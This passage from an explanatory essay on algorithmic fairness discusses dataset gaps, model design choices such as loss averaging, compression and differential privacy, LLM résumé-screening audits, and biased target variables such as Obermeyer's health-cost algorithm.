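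Even FHIBE leaves people out. Contributors had to be adults and pass a short English test. Dividing them by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, which is very few to judge a model by. The photographs are also tidier than those on the web, with people nearer the centre of the frame, and models did better on them in many tasks, so a developer who relied on FHIBE alone might underestimate how often a product fails.

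Different datasets can even give opposite results. Tests of software that detects people in photographs showed higher accuracy for darker skin with FHIBE, but higher accuracy for lighter skin with an older dataset, FACET. When Xiang and colleagues looked only at FHIBE images in which most of the body was visible, they found no significant difference by skin tone. Much of the apparent effect of skin tone seems to have come from how much of each person was visible.

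### Collecting more from minorities

People in minority groups may not want anyone to collect more data about them. A company might collect images of their faces or recordings of their voices, pay them little or nothing, and sell the resulting product mainly to others. A more accurate model may also make it easier to watch them. If a police force uses face recognition mostly in one neighbourhood, for example, the residents there may prefer that the system work badly. Xiang and colleagues warn that collecting more data from marginalised groups can worsen the "hypervisibility" that some of them already face. Companies also have reasons not to collect more data. Barocas, Bradley and colleagues (2017), in *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights*, mention the expense, the intrusion on privacy and the fear that the effort will look like an admission of wrongdoing.

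Defenders of targeted collection reply that the wrong lies in taking people's data without asking or paying them. FHIBE shows that a team can ask and pay, but also that paying can conflict with getting consent. Data suppliers generally offer more for people who are hard to find, which gives others a reason to pose as them. The FHIBE team removed 3,848 images because it suspected that the sender was not the person pictured. In a closer check of 400 of the remaining contributors, it found pictures of 14 online and removed those as well. By trying to pay fairly, the team may have attracted photographs of people who had never consented. High pay can also make it hard for a poor person to refuse, although the team forbade its suppliers to reward contributors for recruiting others.

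Individual consent is also limited because a model trained on the faces of a thousand willing members of a group will work on members who said no. This is the main argument for community control, under which an organisation that answers to the group decides what data to collect, who may use them and for what, and can refuse altogether. This would suit a group that already has such an organisation, but it is much less clear who should decide for a group that is scattered or divided. FHIBE's safeguards apply to individuals, so they don't establish whether a group as a whole wants the products that its data would improve.

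Sometimes a team can avoid collecting more data. Using FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues found that three models for checking whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she". They traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in this group. They suggest making the model less sensitive to hair, which could save a developer from having to gather many more photographs of women.

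## The view that the modelling method is at fault

Xiang and colleagues suggested making face-matching models less sensitive to hair, so as to reduce a gap between groups by changing the model instead of the data. *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (Hooker, 2021) makes the general case for changing the model. Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, replies to those who blame only the data that "algorithms are not impartial, and some design choices are better than others".

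The argument is partly practical. To correct the data, a team has to know in advance which characteristics matter and have them labelled for everyone in the data, which is rarely possible with large collections of images or text. Changing the model may take less work. Hooker also thinks blaming the data lets the people who train models treat bias as someone else's job. On this view, harm comes from data and design together, so two teams with the same flawed data can end up with very different gaps between groups.

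### Why the average favours the majority

To train a model, developers choose a loss, which is a number that gets larger as a prediction gets worse. The computer then adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as it can. If each group k supplies a share αₖ of the data and has an average loss Lₖ, the computer minimises

average loss = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + …

A group that supplies 1% of the data has 1% of the influence. This does little harm if one model can suit everyone, but it matters when groups need different things.

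Suppose a voice assistant has to wait a fixed time before it treats a person as having finished speaking. The best wait is 1 second for 90% of users and 3 seconds for the other 10%, who stammer. If the loss is the square of the difference between the actual wait w and the best one, the average loss is

0.9 × (w − 1)² + 0.1 × (w − 3)²,

which is lowest at w = 1.2 seconds. The majority's loss is then 0.04 and the minority's is 3.24. If the loss is the plain difference instead of its square, the lowest average is at exactly 1 second, and the minority has no influence at all. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use an abstract version of this problem and get the same result.

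The data in this example are accurate, and ten times as much data in the same proportions would give the same answer. Hardt's doubt that a clever technique could make up for having few examples of a minority doesn't apply here, because a shortage of examples isn't the problem. Equal numbers from both groups would only move the squared-loss answer to 2 seconds, which is wrong for everyone. The team needs a different model, such as one that learns how long each user pauses.

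Less obvious choices, such as how long to train a model, can also matter. Hooker points to evidence that neural networks learn rare and difficult patterns late in training. Stopping early to save money may therefore reduce accuracy slightly on average but much more for a minority.

### Exaggerating a pattern

A model can also turn a moderate imbalance in its data into a larger one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model on photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training photographs, but only 16% in the model's predictions for new photographs.

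This can happen because the model predicts the more likely answer when a photograph is unclear. If it could identify the cook's gender in half the photographs and predicted "woman" in all the others, men would make up 16.5% of its predicted cooks. Across 212 activities, the imbalance grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and by 7.2 points for activities that were already at least 70% male or female. In a separate task of naming objects in photographs, the average increase was 3.6 points.

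Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the predictions to keep the proportions close to those in the training data. This reduced the exaggeration by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy and without new photographs. But their method adjusts a large batch of predictions together, so it would be awkward to use in a product that handles one photograph at a time. It also aims only to restore the proportions in the data, where two-thirds of the people shown cooking were already women.

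Tests of language models have had less consistent results. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared the workers that models generated for 41 occupations with US labour statistics and found the same kind of exaggeration, with too few women in male-dominated jobs and too many in female-dominated ones. But in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), ten models wrote stories about people in 106 occupations, and each model's average share of women across those occupations was higher than the real average.

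Later stages of training may explain some of the difference. Developers first train a language model on text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo 7B, whose training data is public. In that data, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. After the first stage, the model slightly exaggerated this shortage of women. Instruction training reduced the shortage, but stereotypes about which jobs women do remained.

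In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed the successor model, OLMo 3, through three further stages of training. At each stage they asked it, without mentioning gender, for stories about workers in 15 occupations. Compared with the initial model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after one stage, 2.77 times after two and 3.14 times after three. If the initial model had chosen a woman half the time, the final one would do so about 76% of the time.

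The text used in the first of these stages contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly associated the 15 occupations with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the text can't explain the shift. This is good evidence that a model doesn't simply copy the proportions in its data, but weaker evidence that the method caused the shift, because the later stages used other data that might have contributed.

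### Making a model smaller

Large models are expensive to run and may not fit on a phone, so developers often compress them. Pruning deletes most of the numbers that make up the model, and quantization stores each number less precisely. Developers usually check that average accuracy has barely fallen.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, tested this on photographs of celebrities, with models that predicted whether a person was blond. Blond men made up just 0.85% of the training photographs and blond women 14%. When the researchers pruned 95% of the numbers, average accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 93.39%. They reported how much each type of error grew, which gives these approximate rates:

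| | Men, full model | Men, pruned | Women, full model | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of non-blond people labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Share of blond people missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise that pruning raised the rate of wrong "blond" labels by 50% for men and only 6% for women. Their other results make this difference less striking. The rate for men started very low, pruning made the model miss blond women more than blond men, and total errors rose by about a quarter for both. The difference by age is clearer, since total errors rose by 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones. So pruning affected groups unequally, but which group it harmed most depends on the kind of error.

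The same effect can occur in products that run on small devices. *Tiny, Always-on and Fragile* (Hutiri, Ding and colleagues, 2022) examined software that recognises short spoken commands. The gap between men and women changed with the sound quality, how the software represented the sound, the size of the model and the pruning settings. An engineer might adjust any of these to save memory or battery power without thinking of it as a decision about fairness.

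*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten language models with 50 compressed versions on 13 sets of questions about social bias. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even when the overall score stayed the same. Bias grew by as much as 18.6% for some groups and fell by as much as 14.1% for others, and larger models were not consistently more stable. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had more reassuring results. Compression mostly left differences between groups unchanged, although unfairness increased in the text that models wrote.

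Although neither result suggests that compression always hurts minorities, they do suggest that a company should repeat its tests for each group after compressing a model, because test results for the full version may no longer apply. Milder compression also helps. In Hua and colleagues' tests, storing each number in 4 bits changed four to six times as many responses as storing it in 8 bits.

### Adding noise to protect privacy

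Models can memorise details from their training data, and an attacker may be able to extract those details. A common defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. Ordinary training calculates a correction to the model from each example and applies the average. Differentially private training first shrinks any correction larger than a set limit, then adds random noise to the total.

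Both steps tend to hurt small groups. A model that has seen few examples of a group makes larger mistakes on it, so those examples produce larger corrections. If the limit is 1, a correction of size 12 is cut by eleven-twelfths, while one of size 3 is cut by two-thirds. Fewer examples also produce a weaker combined signal, which the noise can obscure.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured this with handwritten digits. They reduced the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. Accuracy on 8s was 97% with ordinary training and 77% with private training, while accuracy on 2s fell only from 99% to 98%. Shrinking the corrections without adding noise gave 93% on 8s, so most of the loss came from combining shrinking with noise. In a test with 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500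 darker-skinned ones, private training also reduced accuracy at recognising gender more for the darker-skinned faces.

A company can't solve this simply by leaving out the protection. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mention research in which attacks on training data also affected underrepresented groups more, so those groups may be harmed with or without it.

Later work makes the damage look more avoidable. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) describes an earlier finding that the gap appears mainly when developers reuse settings from ordinary training without adjusting them. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) reports that private training of image generators sometimes reduced quality more for small groups, but that group size did not fully explain the differences.

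With language models, researchers have mostly measured stereotypes instead of accuracy. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) tested VaultGemma-1B in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* They believed it was the only publicly available language model trained privately from the start. It showed less preference for stereotyped sentences than two similar models did, but this improvement did not reliably extend to completing text, answering questions or making predictions about people. A company that relied on the sentence test alone might believe that protecting privacy had made its product fairer.

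### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues studied how a cycle like Lin's, in which users' data improve the product, can harm a minority. People who get poor results leave, and the company then retrains its model on data from those who remain.

Suppose a product has 900 majority users and 100 minority users. In each period, 95% of the majority stay and 80% of the minority do. After five periods, the numbers are

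majority: 900 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 696

minority: 100 × 0.80⁵ ≈ 33.

The minority has fallen from 10% of users to 4.5% (33 of 729). New users won't necessarily restore the balance. If one new user in ten belongs to the minority and the same proportions keep leaving, the minority's share eventually settles at about 2.7%, because majority users stay for 20 periods on average and minority users for only five.

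The calculation assumes that the product stays equally good. If the company retrains the product, the minority has less weight in the average loss because its share is smaller. This can make the product worse for the minority and drive more people away. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated this with two groups that started equal in size and equally well served. By chance, one group became slightly smaller. Training then favoured the other group, and after 500 rounds the smaller one had almost disappeared.

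This is perhaps the strongest argument against blaming only the data, because the data in the simulation began balanced and the method unbalanced them. But the result depends on people leaving in proportion to the errors they experience. A blind person with no better app may stay, and so may someone who has to use a government website. They would then remain in the data and keep their influence on the model, despite experiencing more errors.

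### Language models that screen résumés

Résumé screening is a natural use for method-first development. Language models can already process résumés and job advertisements, so a company can use one to choose whom to interview without doing any training. In doing so, the company accepts someone else's choices about the loss function, training and perhaps compression.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models from eight providers. They adapted a method that economists use on human employers:

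1. They collected about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs.
2. For each job they created four pairs of candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name common among White Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans.
3. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each candidate.
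4. Over 24,024 pairs, they subtracted the share of "yes" answers for Black names from the share for White names.

The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6-point gap in an experiment that sent fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or gender.

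Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later stages of training caused the change, which would fit the shift towards women in OLMo 3. They didn't test this, and the trend is uncertain because they had only one model from 2023. They also regard a preference for Black names as a failure, since a fair screener would treat both candidates alike.

Other recent audits also suggest that there is no one typical bias. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared otherwise identical résumés with and without names. One Claude model rated well-qualified candidates higher when they had a name, whether it was Black, Hispanic or White. A Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower for having a name from any of the three groups. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which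 applications differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Asking a model to rate candidates instead of ranking them made about as much difference as the names did.

A company could reasonably conclude that recent models discriminate by name much less than critics feared, but not that they screen everyone fairly. "Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?" also mentions research in which models made racist judgements from dialect alone, and other work in which the text of résumés revealed applicants' identities even without names. Paired tests of names can't detect either problem. They also can't show whether a model misjudges someone with a foreign qualification or a gap in employment caused by illness, because both candidates in a pair have the same history.

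### When many firms use the same model

Even a model with no gap between groups can do a new kind of harm if many employers use it, because they may all wrongly reject the same people. Suppose each of ten firms wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular qualified applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all use a model that gives the same answer about the same résumé, the chance is 10%.

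Each firm has the same error rate in both cases, so none of them would notice the difference from its own records, but applicants would, because applying elsewhere no longer helps. If the model wrongly rejects 20% of a minority group's qualified applicants, those people can't get an interview at any of the ten firms.

Real employers fall somewhere in between. They advertise different jobs and may give the model different instructions or set different standards. But a few suppliers can reach much of the market. Gao and colleagues write that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software, which is the subject of a discrimination lawsuit. This makes shared mistakes more plausible than when every firm had its own recruiters, although it doesn't mean that the companies all reject the same people.

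Applicants have some protection when firms use different models. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names and Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black ones, so an applicant whom one model marked down might do better with the other. If every firm used the same model, its preference would apply everywhere. Firms could also interview a few of the people the model rejects. If each of ten firms interviewed a random 5% of its rejected applicants, someone whom the shared model rejected at all ten would have about a 40% chance of at least one interview. The firms would interview some unsuitable people, but doing so would also help them find out how often the model was wrong.

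### Training for the worst-off group

If the average loss is the problem, one remedy is to minimise the loss of the worst-off group instead. In the voice assistant example, this gives a wait of 2 seconds. The minority's loss falls from 3.24 to 1, but the majority's rises from 0.04 to 1 and the average from 0.36 to 1. The example exaggerates the trade-off because a single wait time has to suit everyone. A more flexible model can often help a minority with a smaller increase in other groups' loss.

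A team may not know who belongs to which group, so Hashimoto and colleagues developed a version that doesn't require this. The team decides only how small a group it wants to protect, such as 10% of users. This determines a threshold η, and training minimises the average of

(loss − η)² for examples with a loss above η, and 0 for all others.

Training therefore ignores the examples the model already handles well and concentrates on those it handles worst. This is a form of reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence than others. The researchers proved that training this way limits the average loss of every group above the chosen size, whoever its members are.

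They tried it on software that suggests the next word as a person types. They trained ten systems on 366,361 tweets, using five different mixtures of African-American English and standard American English and two training methods. Then 1,000 online workers each copied out ten tweets with the help of one system and said whether they would use it again. The researchers used these answers to simulate what would happen over time. Median satisfaction with tweets in African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would continue rose from 70% to 85%. Results for standard English fell slightly.

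Those figures are encouraging, but the researchers assigned the tweets, so the people typing them didn't necessarily speak the dialect, and no real product gained or lost users. The method also can't reliably distinguish a neglected minority from bad data, because a wrongly labelled example produces a high loss too, and training will concentrate on it. If a hiring manager wrongly marked many women as unsuitable, the method could make the model reproduce those judgements more closely.

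Hashimoto and colleagues say that their method is unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not be those who have historically faced discrimination. The philosopher John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off inspired the method. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge critics' old objection that this principle is too averse to risk, since it can require large sacrifices from most people for a small gain to a few.

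### Choosing among equally accurate models

A less drastic remedy is to build or try several models and, among those that are accurate enough, choose the one with the smallest gap. A company that uses other people's models can do this too. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes a test in which a researcher changed only the words that indicated gender in 617 real records of people in long-term care and asked language models to summarise them. Google's Gemma described men's memory problems and risk of fractures objectively but made the same facts about women sound like emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A care provider that had run this test could have avoided the problem by choosing Llama 3.

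The same idea appears in US discrimination law. If a company's model approves one racial group less often than another, the company may have to replace it with a less discriminatory alternative that works equally well. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to find such an alternative for Upstart, a lender whose model considered applicants' education. In 2020 Upstart agreed to an investigation with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the law firm Relman Colfax. The investigators found that the model approved Black applicants less often than white ones. They then built models using many combinations of the available information and compared the results.

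The investigators used race to compare the models but not to make lending decisions. This avoided a legal difficulty with many fairness techniques, which change how a model treats people according to their race. They found a model with a smaller gap, but it was less accurate, and the law was unclear about how much accuracy a lender had to give up. The search took so long that Upstart had already updated its model. Black and colleagues think the investigators might have found a better alternative sooner if they had looked beyond the choice of inputs, for example at what the model predicted.

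Even a faster search can mislead a team that has little data on the minority. Suppose 20 models all have a true error rate of 12% for a group, and the team tests each on a different sample of 100 people from that group. The best will probably show an error rate of about 6% by luck alone. The team would choose that model and announce that it had halved the group's errors, though the true rate would still be 12%. To discover the mistake, the team would have to test the model again on people it had not used in the search, who may be hard to find if the group is small.

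## The view that the question is at fault

When investigators looked for a fairer version of Upstart's lending model, they varied the information it used but not what it predicted. Some researchers think that much of the harm begins with the choice of what to predict. If a model predicts the wrong thing, more data and better training will only make it predict that thing more accurately. The available data strongly influence this choice, because a team can train a model only on outcomes that somebody has recorded.

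### How a goal becomes a target variable

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how this happened inside a company. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce firm, did more than 50 interviews and took over 400 pages of notes. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers "leads", the details of people who wanted a car loan but had a low credit score or little credit history. CarCorp's project manager hoped data science could improve the quality of the leads, so that dealers would keep buying them.

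The question then changed several times:

1. Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so quality came to mean whether a dealer would finance the person.
2. Dealers had different standards, so the team planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them.
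3. This required records of dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had handled nearly two million leads that year, but few dealers told it whom they had approved. The data scientists advised the company to start collecting this information. Meanwhile, they and the business staff looked for something they could predict with the data they had.
4. CarCorp had approximate credit scores for about 10% of its leads. People with higher scores are more likely to get a loan, so the team tried to predict scores for the other 90%.
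5. The scores came as ranges, and different suppliers used different ones, such as 476–525 and 451–500. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. The team therefore reduced the question to whether someone's score was above 500, which also made the ranges easier to combine.

Many people scored between 476 and 525, a range that spans both sides of the line. At best, the models sorted them slightly more accurately than a coin flip. Free tax statistics for each postcode didn't help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but couldn't find out whether it would be useful without paying first. Two months later, the company halted the project.

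Borrowers' interests counted in this choice only where they coincided with dealers' interests. The matching plan gave most people some chance of reaching a dealer who might lend to them, whereas under the 500 rule CarCorp might never have sent dealers anyone below the cutoff, even though some dealers had lent to such people before. But the matching plan would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, while the 500 rule might have led dealers to consider people they would normally have overlooked. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is clearly fairer, and they report that the team never explicitly discussed the ethics of the choice.

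Neither version covers whether the loan would be good for the borrower. Passi and Barocas mention that people in this position often don't know what credit is available and have trouble negotiating interest rates. A needs-first team might have tried to find each person the cheapest loan they could repay. It would have needed data on interest rates and repayments, which would probably have been even harder to get from dealers than data on their decisions.

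The case is good evidence of how a question can gradually change to fit the available data, but weaker evidence of harm, because the company never finished the product. It is also only one project, although Passi and Barocas saw similar things happen in several others at the firm.

### A harmful question with a good answer

A question can also do harm when the data suit it well. Many US universities try to predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. Passi and Barocas repeat a journalist's example of a university with tuition of $20,000 a year. It could give one poor student a full scholarship, or it could offer $5,000 to each of four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. If all four enrol, they pay

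4 students × $15,000 × 4 years = $240,000.

The better the university's predictions, the more money it makes this way and the less aid it gives to poorer applicants who are just as well qualified. Measuring the error rate for each income group wouldn't reveal the problem, because the predictions could be equally accurate for every group.

Critics disagree about how much data mining is to blame for this. One critic quoted by Passi and Barocas thinks the goal was wrong from the start, and that a university could have used the same methods to find the most diverse class that would reach a certain graduation rate. Another thinks the technology increasingly shapes how universities recruit. The difference matters for data-first development because, if the university wanted richer students anyway, starting from its goals instead of its data would have led to the same product.

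### Predicting cost instead of need

The best-measured example comes from American health care. Many hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who should get them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used commercial product of this kind. By industry estimates, organisations apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

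The product used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. It didn't use race. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered whether to enrol others in the top 45%. The researchers had scores and medical records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White ones.

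As a predictor of cost, the product treated the groups almost equally. For any score R,

average cost of Black patients with score R ≈ average cost of White patients with score R.

At the median score, for example, the averages were $5,147 and $4,995. A team that tested its predictions separately for each group, as defenders of data-first work recommend, would have found little wrong.

Black and White patients with the same score had equal costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the score where patients automatically qualified, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

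The health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a White patient and $1,600 on each condition of a Black patient. A perfect prediction of cost would then be $8,000 for both a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five.

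More data on Black patients wouldn't fix this, because the model would only predict more accurately how little the system spends on them. Training for the worst-off group wouldn't fix it either, because the error being measured would still be the error in predicting cost.

### What changed when the target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of a correction in two ways, and people often quote the larger figure without explaining it. It comes from a simulation that replaced the healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used the illnesses patients had during the year in question, information no model could have had in advance.

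The researchers also trained three new models, which differed only in their target variables, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Target variable | Black patients among those selected | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
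| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A product that predicted illness would therefore have selected nearly twice as many Black patients as one that predicted cost. It would have been worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that wants to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes don't reduce costs overall and mainly prevent medical crises.

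The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so this count probably still understates the needs of people with poor access to care. For that reason, the correction may have been too small.

Doctors had the final say over most places but corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing those with the most predicted illnesses among patients with similar scores would have made it 26.9%.

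When Obermeyer and colleagues told the manufacturer about their findings, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, and changed nothing else in the system. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers said they hoped a future version of the product would include such improvements.

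It is less clear whether hospitals ever received them. New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum makes the product, Impact Pro, to prove that it wasn't discriminatory or stop using it, as FOX 5 NY reported in *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. In 2023, *Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, described Impact Pro as still in use and gave health-care costs as its target. But the paper took the target from the 2019 study, so Optum may have changed it by then.

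The problem went well beyond one company. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used products of this type by how well they predicted cost. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the society, eight leading insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment on the findings.

### Whether to base the decision on a prediction at all

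Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable", meaning that developers can remove this kind of bias by choosing a better target. Wang and colleagues conclude from the same product that a whole class of systems, which they call predictive optimization, has flaws that a better target won't remove.

Predictive optimization is the use of machine learning to predict something about a person's future and make a decision about them based on that prediction. For example, a university does this if it admits applicants according to their predicted grades, but not if it uses a fixed test score or a model that imitates its admissions officers' past decisions. Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and other documents, found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child protection.

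One objection is that an accurate prediction may not identify the people a decision would help. A model may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring won't help if the student is leaving because their family is moving to another city. The decision can also change the outcome. Setting a higher bail because someone seems likely to reoffend may make reoffending more likely. Even the improved health-care model depends on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care.

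Another objection is that people's futures are hard to predict. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, even though it had access to 137 pieces of information about each defendant. A simple formula using two pieces of information did about as well. A tool can also do much worse in practice than its maker says. Epic, a health-care software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic claimed that, between 76% and 83% of the time, the tool would give a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't. Researchers later found that it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

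Some tools perform badly because the people they are used on differ from the people in the training data. The Public Safety Assessment, another court tool, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 places. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so courts there detained too many people.

Wang and colleagues add that proxies rarely match what people care about and that groups with different rates of an outcome will have different rates of some kind of error. Statistical corrections, such as those Amsterdam tried on a welfare model, leave the causes of those differences in place. People also need a way to challenge mistakes, but explaining decisions and hearing appeals take up much of the time that automation was supposed to save. People adapt to whatever a system measures, which favours those who know how it works. A proposal to give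 kidneys to the patients likely to gain the most years of life failed partly because it could have rewarded people for letting their kidneys fail while they were young.

An invented example shows how these problems combine. A state replaces its minimum driving age with a model of accident risk, hoping to license more teenagers and have fewer crashes. Accidents are rare, so the developers use speeding offences as a proxy. Wealth and neighbourhood predict risk in the model, and teenagers in poor areas lose the right to drive for reasons they can't discover or change. Wang and colleagues think that most people would reject this system, and that people accept similar systems in courts and banks mainly because they are used to them.

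In the 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues call predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". They mean that developers should have to show that a system avoids these flaws before anyone uses it, whereas at present critics have to show that it does harm. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they drop this phrase and write that such systems fail on their own terms. Both versions allow exceptions. In the draft, they don't strongly object to a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday. They ask for much more justification when a government makes the decision, when the person can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, or when the decision imposes a burden such as jail.

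Wang and colleagues found at least some support for each of their seven objections in all eight cases. But in many instances that support came from a similar product or from their own analysis, often because the company had published little. They also chose the eight products for their importance, so less consequential uses may do better.

### Replies to the case against prediction

Some decisions may need only a prediction. In 2015 Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared them to deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the weather, so a person only needs to know whether it will rain. They thought many policy problems were similar, and two of them later worked on the health-care study. Wang and colleagues reply that they haven't found a real policy problem of this kind, because how people respond to the decision always matters.

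Another reply is that people deciding without algorithms may do worse. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2019), the computer scientist Rayid Ghani said his team had compared algorithms with human decisions in public health, criminal justice and education, and that the algorithms were biased, but less so than the people. The analyses were unpublished, so it is hard to know how much weight to give them. But the comparison is the right one, since a judge who sets bail without a model is still predicting what the defendant will do.

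Simple rules have problems too. Governments rarely test whether their rules for allocating benefits achieve anything, and well-organised groups can get favourable treatment. Wang and colleagues accept this but think governments could test their rules. They also cite evidence that a well-designed formula, simple enough to work out by hand, can often match machine learning. When there isn't enough for everyone, they suggest a lottery among all who meet a minimum standard.

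Recent research on allocating scarce resources partly supports this position. *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (2026) finds that the systems for allocating lungs, livers and kidneys can't guarantee better outcomes than random selection, and that improving their predictions might not help. However, a system without such a guarantee may still do well in practice, and the proposed remedy is to train models for the decision they will inform, which would correct the question but still rely on predictions.

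Better predictions are sometimes a poor use of money. Suppose a programme has 30 places and half the people its model selects need one, so it helps 15. Raising that share to 60% with a better model would help three more. Doubling the number of places would help 12 more, even if only 40% of the additional people needed one. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model, in which expanding access does far more good than improving predictions when places are very scarce and the predictions are at least slightly informative. Improving the model could still be the better use of money in a particular case, since extra places may cost much more.

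It may also be better to direct help to whole places instead of selected individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a model by Shirali and colleagues in which selecting individuals works better than selecting whole units, such as neighbourhoods, only if inequality between units is low and the budget is high. A city with little money and one very poor district might therefore do more good by helping everyone in that district, and it wouldn't need to collect data on each resident.

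These results suggest that a team should compare prediction with simpler options before starting work on a model, and a method-first team is unlikely to make that comparison. They don't show that prediction is illegitimate.

### Testing the question before building

The most concrete remedy is to test whether a proxy measures the goal. A team could do this as follows:

1. It writes down what the product is meant to achieve, without mentioning the data.
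2. It lists the outcomes it could train a model to predict.
3. For a sample of people, it obtains a better measure of the goal than the product itself would use.
4. It compares people from different groups who have the same value of the proxy. If one group is consistently worse off by the better measure, the proxy is biased against that group.
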